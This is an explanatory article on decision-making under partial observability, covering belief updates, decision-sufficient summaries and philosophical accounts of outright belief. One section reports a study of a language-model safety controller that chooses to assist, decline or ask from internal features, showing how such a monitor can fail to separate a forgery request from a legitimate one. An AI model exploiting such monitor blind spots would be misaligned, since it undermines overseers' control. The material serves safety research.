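# Does safe decision-making need a full belief, or only a summary of it?

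## What are a belief state, a summary and decision-time safety?

Decision-making under partial observability means choosing actions when some of the relevant facts can't be observed. An automatic insulin pump receives readings of a patient's glucose, but not of how much of the last meal the gut has yet to absorb. A robot in an office building may be unable to tell which of several similar corridors it is facing. In both cases the agent, the person or machine choosing the actions, has to act on incomplete information, and a wrong action can do harm.

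One well-established approach is to keep a probability for every possible condition of the world and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. Another is to keep something smaller that serves the current decision, such as an estimate of how likely each action is to cause harm soon. This usually takes less computation and memory. Whether it supports equally safe decisions depends on what it leaves out and what the agent will have to decide later.

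### States, observations and histories

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, then connected that work to artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts:

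- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward that the agent can expect from action a in state s;
- a set of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the world to state s′.

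The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Safety can be expressed as a penalty in the reward or as a separate limit on how often something may go wrong.

A state is a description of the world complete enough that no other fact about the past would help predict what comes next. The "Markov" in the name refers to this property. What the state must include depends on the process. If a machine becomes more likely to overheat as the day goes on, its temperature alone is not a state, but its temperature and the time of day together may be.

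An observation is what the agent perceives after it acts, and it may be noisy or ambiguous. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the example of a simulated running robot whose sensors might report how fast each joint is turning but not its angle. A single reading doesn't reveal the robot's posture, but an agent that remembers past readings can add them up to work out the angles.

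The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes past rewards and safety signals, because the agent perceives them too. An agent that remembers its whole history loses no information, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) points out that any random process becomes Markov if the state is its complete past. But this does not compress the history. With two actions and two possible observations, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, and a rule for acting would need an entry for each.

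### How an agent updates a belief

A belief state is a probability distribution over all the possible current states, given the history. Suppose that an agent holds a belief b, which assigns each state s the probability b(s). It takes action a and then observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s is the predicted probability that the action brought the world to s′, calculated before taking the observation into account. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

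Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a row of four squares, numbered from west to east, with a goal on square 3. The agent can tell when it is on the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. An agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At first, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three squares without the goal. It tries to move east and does not see the goal.

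| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The entry of 0.300 for square 2 in the middle row is the chance that the agent started on square 1 and moved successfully, 0.333 × 0.9. The agent ends up on square 1 only if a move from square 1 or square 2 fails. Because the agent did not see the goal, the probability of square 3 becomes zero, and dividing the other entries by their total of 0.667 gives the last row. If the agent moves east once more and again sees no goal, the same calculation gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

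An agent that remembers only the most probable state has no record of how uncertain it is. After the first move, for example, squares 2 and 4 are tied as the most probable, and the goal is east of one and west of the other. If the agent settled on either square, it would have even odds of heading the wrong way. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that an agent needs to take its uncertainty into account, because a lost agent may do best to stop and read a map.

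Each update needs only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard the rest of the history as it goes. The agent also needs a model of the world and a starting belief, and the updated belief is only as good as these. A commenter on *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, showed how much the starting belief can matter. Suppose someone draws three jellybeans from a bowl, and all three are red. If the bowl began with ten red beans and ten white ones, the next bean is red with probability 7/17. If whoever filled the bowl picked each bean's colour at random with even odds, the probability is still 1/2. If every proportion of red beans was equally likely, it is 4/5. Earlier in the same exchange, the essay's author had agreed that no starting belief is uniquely justifiable, but held that a starting belief and a set of observations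 together determine a single updated belief.

Belief states also take a lot of computation and memory. A world with 20 independent yes-or-no facts has over a million states, and the agent needs a probability for every one. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller describe computing or even representing "a full belief state" as intractable for large problems. Liu and colleagues add that accurate updates require models of the world and the sensors, and that these models are often unavailable in practice.

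### Two meanings of "full belief"

In the papers just mentioned, a "full" belief is a distribution that gives a probability for every state. Some philosophers instead use "full belief" to mean taking a proposition to be true, with no degree attached. They contrast it with credence, which is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. After its second move in the example above, the agent has a credence of 0.736 that it is on square 4. If it treated being on square 4 as a fact and planned accordingly, it would have a full belief in the philosophers' sense, but it would have discarded the probabilities of the other squares, which a full belief in the papers' sense includes.

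From here on, "full belief" always means the whole distribution. The philosophers' notion goes by its other common name, outright belief.

### Sufficient for what?

Statisticians call any function of the data a statistic. An agent's data are its history, so the latest observation, the number of alarms to date and the average of the last ten readings are all statistics. A summary is a statistic that the agent keeps in place of the history. The full belief is therefore also a summary, though often a large one.

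Computing a statistic cannot add information about the world, and it generally loses some. A statistic is sufficient for a question when it loses nothing that bears on that question. Ronald Fisher introduced the concept in the early 1920s for questions about the unknown parameters of a statistical model. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias p lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Every sequence with seven heads has the same probability, p⁷(1 − p)³, so the number of heads contains all the information the tosses provide about p. But it is not sufficient for the questions of how the last toss landed or whether the coin's bias changed halfway through, because the order of the tosses bears on both.

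The full belief is sufficient for inferring the current state, so an agent that has computed it correctly would learn nothing more about the state by rereading its old observations. *The Bayesian Agent* explains that the belief is also minimal, meaning that an agent cannot compress it further without losing information about the state. This is because one can calculate the belief from any statistic that preserves everything the history reveals about the state, so no such statistic can contain less information than the belief.

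An agent trying to maximise its expected sum of rewards in a POMDP gains nothing from remembering more than the full belief. This is because the expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation.

A single decision may need far less. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) considers two cases, one where an outcome has probability 0.55 and one where it has probability 0.95. If the task is only to say whether the outcome will occur, and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the best answer is "yes" in both cases, so a summary can lump them together without making the decision worse. If the task is to report the probability itself, and the penalty depends on how accurate the report is, the summary has to keep the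 two cases apart. The evidence is the same in both tasks, and only the penalty differs. A summary is decision-sufficient, in the sense that matters for safety, when the best rule that uses it does as well on a given decision as the best rule that uses all the available information. This notion is narrower than Fisher's, which concerns the information that data contain about a parameter, and narrower than the one David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s, which compares sources of information by how well they serve across a range of decision problems.

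When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, it must also be able to update its summary. Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, therefore requires the summary to determine which actions are available, the likely outcome and cost of each, and how the summary itself will change. An information state is a summary from which the agent can predict both the outcome of each action and the summary's next value. The full belief is one example, but an agent can sometimes act on less. Vernade and colleagues note that an agent can act optimally using only the mean of its belief when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. In nonlinear systems, using only the mean is generally suboptimal, in part because the spread of the belief indicates when gathering more information would be worthwhile.

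### Safety at the moment of choice

Decision-time safety is whether an agent's next action is acceptably safe, given what the agent knows when it chooses. The natural measure is near-term risk, the probability that an action leads to a safety violation within a short, fixed time. This risk depends on the action as well as the situation. Liu and colleagues observe that two doses of insulin can carry quite different risks of dangerously low blood sugar even when the current glucose reading is the same. Their controller chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is within a limit. If there are none, it takes the least risky action.

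An agent with a full belief can calculate an action's near-term risk. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that the action would cause a violation there, then adds up the results. Liu and colleagues instead train a model to estimate the risk from recent history, without computing a belief. They present this as a practical substitute in the tasks they study, and say that it does not make full beliefs unnecessary in general.

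Suppose a machine is cool, warm or hot, and an agent cannot observe which. The agent can choose "run", which may cause a safety violation with a probability that depends on the temperature, or "vent", which is always safe. Each action is allowed at most a 0.06 probability of a violation. A violation neither ends the episode nor changes the temperature. The table gives the probability of a violation in each state, along with two beliefs the agent might hold.

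| Temperature | Violation if "run" | Violation if "vent" | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Warm | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Hot | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The near-term risk of "run" is then:

Belief A: 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.055

Belief B: 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.055

Both figures are below 0.06, so the agent may run the machine under either belief. Under belief A, the machine has a one in twenty chance of being hot, which accounts for more than half of the risk. Under belief B, the machine is more likely to be warm than cool, but it cannot be hot. An agent that stored only its two risk figures, 0.055 for "run" and 0 for "vent", could not tell from them which belief it held. Can the agent safely forget this difference?

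## When can a single decision do without the full belief?

If the agent only has to choose between running the machine and venting it, it can safely forget whether it held belief A or belief B, because of how the benefit of running and the harm of a violation combine.

### Two actions and a threshold

Suppose that running the machine brings a benefit G, that a violation costs L, and that venting brings neither benefit nor harm. If p is the probability of a violation, running is worth G − pL on average and venting is worth 0. The agent should therefore run the machine when

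p ≤ G ÷ L

With a benefit G of 6 and a loss L of 100, the threshold is 0.06, which is the limit in the example above. If a violation also destroys the benefit, running is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and the threshold becomes G ÷ (G + L), or about 0.057. If venting also carries a risk q, the agent should compare G ÷ L with p − q. When a regulator or designer sets the limit directly, nobody has to state G or L, but the limit still implies a ratio between them.

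Now let w be the probability that the machine is warm and h the probability that it is hot. The probability that it is cool is whatever remains, 1 − w − h. Every possible belief is then a point in a triangle, whose corners represent certainty that the machine is cool, warm or hot. The near-term risk of running is 0.1w + 0.6h, so the beliefs at which running only just meets the limit form a straight line across the triangle:

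0.1w + 0.6h = 0.06

At one end of the line, the agent believes the machine is warm with probability 0.6 and otherwise cool; at the other, it believes the machine is hot with probability 0.1 and otherwise cool. The agent should run the machine if its belief is on the line or on the same side as the "certainly cool" corner, and vent it otherwise. The "run" region covers 6% of the triangle. Beliefs A and B both lie inside it, on a parallel line where the risk is 0.055.

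One bit is therefore enough for this decision. An agent that stores only "run" or "vent" always takes the same action as one that stores the full belief, so it does equally well. It also has no reason to doubt the bit later. If it stored "run" and no longer knows which of many beliefs led to that answer, its belief is now the average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely each one was. Because the risk is a weighted sum of the state probabilities, the risk under the averaged belief is the average of the separate risks, with the same weights. Each of those risks was at most 0.06, so their average is too.

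The bit works only for the threshold that produced it. If the penalty for a violation rose from 100 to 150, the threshold would fall to 0.04, and "run" could stand for a risk of 0.03, which is below the new threshold, or 0.055, which is above it. An agent that had stored the risk itself could still choose correctly.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) states that, in general, a summary is sufficient for a decision exactly when the best action given all the data can be worked out from the summary alone. The paper presents this condition as David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam's theory restricted to a single decision problem. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) cites another forerunner, a 1975 work in which Takeuchi and Akahira used expected losses to define when a summary is adequate for prediction.

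### Choices among several actions

Suppose the agent can also run the machine slowly, which halves the probability of a violation in every state. At full speed, the machine produces ten units of output when cool, two when warm and none when hot. At low speed, it produces six units at any temperature. The agent wants as much output as possible without exceeding a risk of 0.06.

| Action | Risk under belief A | Risk under belief B | Expected output under belief A | Expected output under belief B |
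|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at full speed | 0.055 | 0.055 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Run slowly | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 6 | 6 |
| Vent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risks are the same under both beliefs, but full speed is best under belief A and low speed is best under belief B. Full speed produces more when 8w + 10h is less than 4, and the boundary where the sum equals 4 is a second straight line across the triangle. The sum is 2.5 under belief A and 4.4 under belief B, so the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of this line.

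An agent that kept only the risks would have to treat the two beliefs alike. If the beliefs were equally likely, its best choice would be to run at full speed every time, producing 6.55 units on average. An agent with the full belief would average 6.75. Both agents would respect the risk limit, so keeping only the risks reduces output here but not safety.

To choose the most rewarding action within a risk limit, an agent needs each action's risk and expected reward. With three actions, that is six numbers, which is more than the two that describe the whole belief in the machine example. But in a world where 20 yes-or-no facts can occur in any combination, six numbers could replace more than a million. If harm counts as a fixed loss of reward, the agent needs only one number per action, which is the expected reward minus that loss times the risk. Once the agent has worked out which action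 is best, it needs to remember only that action.

An "action" can also be reporting a number or a forecast, and Sevetlidis covers two further penalties for such reports. If the penalty is the squared error, the summary needs only the mean of the quantity being predicted. If it is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, the summary needs the whole distribution over outcomes.

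*Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) covers problems such as finding the cheapest route, where the total cost is a weighted sum of the choices made. It proves that a forecast of the costs can be compressed to the components that affect the choice, without changing any decision. For example, a toll on a bridge that every route crosses cannot affect which route is cheapest, so the forecast can leave it out. This compression depends on knowing the decision in advance because, according to *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026), nothing weaker than full statistical sufficiency serves every finite decision problem equally well.

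### Measuring what a summary loses

A summary that isn't sufficient may still be nearly good enough. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, developed a way to measure the shortfall and separate it from other causes of bad decisions. They studied a controller that decides whether a language model should assist with a request, decline it or ask for clarification. The controller receives a few features of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than the request itself. In some tests it also receives the policy that governs what the model may do.

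Li and Shen give each strategy a loss between 0 and 1 in each state, covering both safety and response quality. To test whether an input is decision-sufficient, they compare the best controller that uses it with the best controller that has access to the full state. Both controllers choose from the same strategies, with the same losses and state probabilities.

The "full state" in this comparison is the complete record of the situation, the policy and the evidence, which is closer to what this reference calls the history than to the hidden facts about the world. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Under belief A, an operator who could observe the machine's temperature would run it only when it was cool, gaining 0.70 × 6 = 4.2 on average. An agent with the full belief would gain 6 − 0.055 × 100 = 0.5, which is 3.7 less, but no agent with the same observations could do better.

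Li and Shen compare four average losses, which they call "risks". In this report, "risk" still means a probability of harm. The table shows their results for the language model Qwen2.5, using features from two of its layers.

| Controller | Average loss with 2 features (layer 17) | Average loss with 16 features (layer 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller with the full state | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Best controller with the features, using any rule | 0.494 | 0.398 |
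| Best controller with the features, using an allowed type of rule | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Controller obtained by fitting a rule to data | 0.541 | 0.466 |

Each row adds a restriction, so the loss never falls from one row to the next. The rise in loss from using the features instead of the full state is the information gap, which is zero when the features are decision-sufficient. Limiting the type of rule adds an accessibility gap, and fitting the rule imperfectly adds a fitting gap. With 16 features, the three gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022.

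A developer can use these figures to decide what to change. The rules in the table were affine, meaning each feature shifts the probability of a strategy by a fixed amount. When Li and Shen also allowed pairs of features to have a joint effect, the accessibility gap for the 16 features fell from 0.047 to 0.007. In a separate experiment on a fixed set of 144 states, fitting the rule to all of them instead of a sample of 16 reduced the average fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Neither change can reduce the information gap. That requires a different input, because every controller has to treat two requests alike if they produce identical inputs. The same is true of a safety filter that acts on learned features.

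When the input has a finite number of possible values, the information gap can be calculated exactly. Two on/off features, for example, have four possible outputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The calculation has three steps:

1. Group together the states that produce the same output.
2. Within each group, calculate the average loss of each strategy, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and choose the strategy with the lowest.
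3. Average these lowest losses over the groups, weighted by how often each output occurs, and subtract the average loss that the best controller would have with the full state.

This finds the true optimum because the choice for one output doesn't affect the losses for another. The gap is zero only if each group has a single strategy that is best in all of its states with nonzero probability. The method isn't new, and *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* describes its own version as "ordinary Bayes-risk bookkeeping".

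Li and Shen illustrate the calculation with two requests to another language model, SmolLM2. The policy allowed help with respectful messages about accommodations but not with fabricating medical documents. One user wanted a polite acknowledgment, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. Another wanted a fake letter from a clinician to obtain approval without a review. Both requests produced the output 00.

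| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the referral and decline to write the letter, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100) ÷ 2 = 0.050. With only the output 00, it has to choose one strategy for both. Its best choice is to decline, with an average loss of 0.3125, so the information gap is 0.2625. Declining prevents the forgery but also withholds legitimate help, and a measure that counted only harmful responses would not capture that loss. Li and Shen picked this pair after inspecting their data, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

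The result also depends on how often each request occurs. A controller that receives 00 has, in effect, a belief about which request it is dealing with, and its best choice again depends on a threshold. Declining has the lowest average loss if more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the requests are for fake letters, and assisting does below that. If one request in ten were for a fake letter, the best controller would assist every time, including with every fake letter. Yet the information gap would be only 0.07, much less than when the two requests are equally common.

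### When every pair agrees but the group does not

Because a strategy can do well on average but fail badly in a rare state, Li and Shen also consider the worst case. A strategy's regret in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best strategy for that state. For a group of states with the same output, they look for the strategy, or random mixture of strategies, with the smallest maximum regret.

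For the two requests above, the best mixture is to decline with probability 4/7 and assist with probability 3/7, which gives an expected regret of 0.3 for either request. The largest information gap the pair could produce is also 0.3, and it occurs when 3/7 of the requests are for fake letters. A designer who considers any forgery unacceptable would reject a controller that writes the fake letter three times in seven, and would need a higher loss for forgery or a strict limit on it.

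Li and Shen prove that the average regret of the best shared choice is at most its worst-case regret, and at least the worst-case regret multiplied by the probability of the rarest state. A small average regret therefore doesn't rule out a large regret in a rare state.

Checking pairs of states is not enough to test a summary. Every two states with the same output can have a best strategy in common even when no strategy is best for the whole group. Li and Shen give an example with three states and three strategies, in which a different strategy is wrong in each state.

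| State | Loss if "ask" | Loss if "decline" | Loss if "assist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only declining is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only assisting is wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only asking is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of these states share a strategy with no loss. Asking, for example, works both where only declining is wrong and where only assisting is wrong. But every strategy is wrong in one of the three states, so a controller that can't tell them apart has no strategy that is safe in all of them. Choosing at random still leaves a regret of at least 1/3 in some state, because the regret in each state is the probability of choosing the strategy that is wrong there, and these three probabilities add up to 1. Choosing each strategy a third of the time keeps the regret at 1/3 in every state, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

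The groups of states that need checking are no larger than the number of strategies. Li and Shen show this with Helly's theorem, a result about when convex sets have a point in common. If there are m strategies and a group of states has no acceptable shared choice, then some m or fewer of those states already have none. Checking pairs is therefore enough for a choice between "run" and "vent", but three strategies also require checking triples.

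The same analysis gives the number of outputs a summary needs. It never needs more outputs than there are strategies, because each output can name a best strategy. It may need fewer. In the three-state example, two outputs are enough, "ask" for the two states where asking is right and "decline" for the state where asking is wrong.

But fixing a summary one conflict at a time can create new ones. Suppose three states each have a different best strategy, and a summary with two outputs merges two of those states. Separating them without adding an output means merging one of them with the third state, which creates another conflict. Li and Shen therefore check every group in the redesigned summary, including those that combine states the old summary kept apart.

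### An audit of features from language models

Li and Shen applied these ideas to three small language models, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Phi-4-mini. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. In the main tests, the controller received only two features, each marked as active or inactive. Li and Shen chose these two by ranking features by how much each one alone reduced the loss on a set of 144 states. The requests were synthetic and covered areas such as payroll changes, building access and exports of research data.

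Human ratings were available only for SmolLM2. Two volunteers from the researchers' university rated 528 responses, one for each of the three strategies in 176 states. They scored safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Safety and adherence together made up 60% of the total. The volunteers first worked independently, then discussed 100 responses they had scored differently and agreed on final scores.

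| States | Autoencoder | Information gap with features only | Information gap with features and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from new policy areas | First | 0.1484 | 0.1166 |
| 96 from new policy areas | Second | 0.1334 | 0.1082 |
| 80 from the original areas | First | 0.0776 | 0.0345 |
| 80 from the original areas | Second | 0.0990 | 0.0353 |

On the 96 states from new policy areas, a controller with full information would have had an average loss of 0.186. The lowest possible loss for a controller with two features and the policy text was about 0.303 for one autoencoder and 0.295 for the other, so missing policy text can't explain the whole gap. The gaps were smaller on the other 80 states, but those states were a less demanding test because they included areas that Li and Shen had used to select the features. The gaps remained when the researchers used either volunteer's original ratings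 alone.

Two on/off features could in principle have carried all the information the controller needed, because they have four possible outputs and three are enough to identify the best of three strategies. Li and Shen confirmed that, with freely chosen labels, three outputs would have eliminated all regret on the 96 states. The selected features had enough outputs but didn't preserve all the distinctions the controller needed. Those distinctions may have been missing from the model's activations, or they may have been lost in the autoencoder, the selection of features or the reduction to on/off values. The comparison doesn't show which.

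Giving the controller more features reduced the gap, and with 32 features and the policy, the gap was zero on both sets of human-rated states. This doesn't show that the features would help with a new request, because when almost every state has its own output, a lookup table can assign each one its best strategy. On the 96 states, the 32 features produced 91 distinct outputs with one autoencoder and 92 with the other, and none of these outputs had occurred among the 144 states used to select the features.

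The combined rating covers policy adherence and usefulness as well as safety, so it is not a probability of harm. When Li and Shen repeated the calculation on the 96 states, the gaps were 0.0521 and 0.0312 with only the safety scores and about 0.20 with only the policy-adherence scores. Much of the loss in the main result therefore came from responses that broke the policy or were less useful, rather than from ones the volunteers considered unsafe.

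Li and Shen also had other language models score the responses and found information gaps for all three of the models they studied. For Phi-4-mini, with the policy supplied and one of the other models as the scorer, the gaps ranged from 0.033 to 0.056. But automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. For SmolLM2, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.38.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the recorded scores as the true expected losses. The volunteers rated only one response for each strategy in each state, and another response might have earned a different score. Li and Shen illustrate the resulting bias with two strategies whose scores are each 0 or 1 with even odds. Both have a true expected loss of 0.5, but the lower of the two scores averages 0.25. Choosing the lowest score in every state therefore makes full information look more valuable than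 it is. Chance differences tend to cancel out when the controller must choose one strategy for a large group of states, so noise usually makes the measured advantage of full information too large. The study's confidence intervals show how the results vary with the mix of policy areas but don't correct for this bias.

The automatic scores suffer less from this problem because they average five responses for each strategy. On the same 96 states, with the policy supplied, the gaps were 0.046 and 0.043, less than half of those from the human ratings. But the scorers differed as well as the number of responses, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to noise.

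All these results concern a single reply and a fixed set of three strategies. Adding a fourth strategy, such as helping with only the permitted part of a request, could change both the lowest achievable loss and the information gap.

There is even less evidence for group conflicts. Li and Shen built a test case in which three states shared an output and had the losses in the three-state table above. They also searched for a group conflict among natural-language requests and found one candidate, but the conflict disappeared when they retested it with different paraphrases, new responses and several scoring prompts. Checking pairs can provably miss a conflict, but the experiments do not show how often this happens with real requests.

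## Is outright belief a good enough summary for people who act under risk?

A one-bit summary can be enough for a single decision with a fixed threshold. An outright belief is also a one-bit summary, but people reuse it across decisions, and a mistake that does almost no harm in one decision may kill someone in another.

### How outright belief simplifies reasoning

*Change in View* (2008), a chapter reprinted from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1986 book, treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing as far as the principles of reasoning are concerned. Harman doubted that people could reason with credences instead. To update them exactly, a person would need a conditional credence for every possible body of evidence, and just ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible outcomes. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel agrees that nobody stores this much, but replies that people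 can still reason approximately with credences. On the view she examines, people use both credences and outright beliefs, and the outright beliefs let them ignore small chances of error.

In her example, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match will be.

| City | Credence that the match is there | Chance of rain there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
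| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The exact chance of rain is the weighted average, 0.772. A person who outright believes that the match is in New York or Boston can ignore the last row and average 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.8. This is slightly wrong, but close enough for most purposes.

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes or pay a $5 fine. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has only even odds of stopping near the shop. The express is cheaper on average, at $3 against $4.50. If Renzo also considers a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another, he has four cases to think about instead of two. The averages become $3.0003 and $4.5002, so his choice stays the same.

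Renzo could keep adding possibilities until the shop closed. He also can't always deliberate about which ones to ignore, because that deliberation would have to ignore some too. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must be disposed to treat some uncertain propositions as true automatically, and they take this disposition to be at least part of what belief is. Other philosophers disagree about the purpose of belief. For example, MacFarlane (2023) argues in *Belief* that it serves to coordinate people rather than to explain an individual's choices.

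### The Lockean thesis and the lottery

The simplest way to connect outright belief with credence is the Lockean thesis, which holds that a person believes a proposition, or ought to, exactly when her credence in it exceeds some threshold below 1. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* identifies two drawbacks of this thesis. It allows a person to believe several propositions without believing their conjunction, and it allows her beliefs to contradict one another.

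A lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner shows both problems. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so a person who follows the Lockean thesis believes of every ticket that it will lose. She also believes that any four given tickets will all lose, which has probability 0.96, but not that any five will, because 0.95 doesn't exceed the threshold. Yet she is certain that her 100 beliefs about individual tickets are not all true, because one ticket must win. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't solve the problem, because a lottery with more than 10,000 tickets produces the same contradiction.

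One could deny that people believe their lottery tickets will lose, and Harman notes that intuitions about this waver. If Mary is justified in believing that her ticket will lose, it is hard to see why she should have bought it. Yet her ticket is more likely to lose than many newspaper reports are to be true, and people usually accept that she can learn things from a newspaper.

Combining beliefs can be dangerous even when they don't contradict one another. Suppose a cook uses 20 ingredients, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being free of nuts. Each passes the 0.95 threshold, but the probability that the whole meal is free of nuts is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the cook treats each ingredient as safe and concludes that the meal is safe, she ignores an 18% chance that it contains nuts.

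### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps a version of the Lockean thesis but restricts which thresholds a person may use. A proposition is stable if its probability would stay above one half after the person learned anything compatible with it. A rational person has one strongest belief, which must be stable, and believes whatever follows from it. Her threshold is the probability of that belief.

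If there are finitely many possibilities and the proposition is less than certain, the test is simply whether each possibility it allows is more probable than all the excluded ones combined. This is because the proposition must remain more likely than not even after the worst compatible news, which would leave only the least likely allowed possibility and all the excluded ones. "The match is in New York or Boston" passes because each city has a credence of 0.48 and the excluded city has only 0.04. "The match is in Boston" fails because Boston's 0.48 is less than the excluded cities' combined 0.52.

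This solves the problem of conjunction. All of the person's beliefs follow from the strongest one, so their conjunction is at least as probable as that belief. In the 100-ticket lottery, she can't rule out even one ticket, because each remaining ticket is only as likely to win as the excluded one. She therefore believes that some ticket will win, but not that any particular ticket will lose. But what she believes depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes only between her ticket winning and losing, "it will lose" has probability 0.99 and passes the test.

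A stable belief can still be unsafe to act on. If the cook considers every combination of ingredients with and without nuts, "the whole meal is free of nuts" is stable, because its probability is 0.82 and all the other combinations together have a probability of only 0.18. The theory therefore permits her to believe it, despite the 18% chance that she is wrong. Her only more cautious options would be to rule out nothing, or to rule out only combinations in which at least 19 of the 20 ingredients contain nuts.

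Leitgeb accepts that beliefs simplify reasoning, but admits that people can't fully meet his ideal standards for belief. Staffel objects that if simplification is the main purpose of belief, a standard that makes beliefs too hard to manage can't be right.

### A sandwich and a severe allergy

Ross and Schroeder describe two versions of a lunch. In both, Hannah has put three sandwiches in the refrigerator and told Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first version, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter. Sarah tells her it is the one on the right and that she can have it.

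In the second version, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, who has a severe peanut allergy. Peanut butter would kill him, almond butter would be harmless, and he slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but can't tell peanut butter from almond butter, so she gives him the tuna. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same as before.

Sarah's choice makes sense under some illustrative numbers. Suppose her credence that the almond butter is on the right is 0.999, that Algernon would gain 1 from eating it instead of tuna, and that his death would be a loss of 1,000,000. Giving him the sandwich on the right then has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −999, compared with 0 for the tuna. By the threshold rule, Sarah would need to be about 99.9999% sure. If a mistake would only disappoint Almira, at a loss of 1, the same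 sandwich is worth 0.998. So if Sarah relied only on an outright belief that the almond butter is on the right, she would make the better choice for Almira but could kill Algernon.

### Do higher stakes change what a person knows?

One response is that Sarah knows which sandwich is on the right when she serves Almira, but not when she serves Algernon. Philosophers call this dependence of knowledge on practical interests "pragmatic encroachment". The underlying idea is older. Fantl and McGrath begin *Pragmatic Encroachment* with Richard Rudner's 1953 claim that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be.

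Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. A person knows something only if her position is strong enough for her to rely on it.
2. Whether a given position is strong enough, even one compatible with knowledge, can depend on the stakes.
3. So whether she knows can depend on the stakes.

The second step assumes that people can know things without being certain of them. If knowledge required certainty, anyone who knew something could rely on it whatever the stakes, but people would know very little. Fantl and McGrath say they accept the conclusion reluctantly, because they know of no adequate defence of the certainty requirement.

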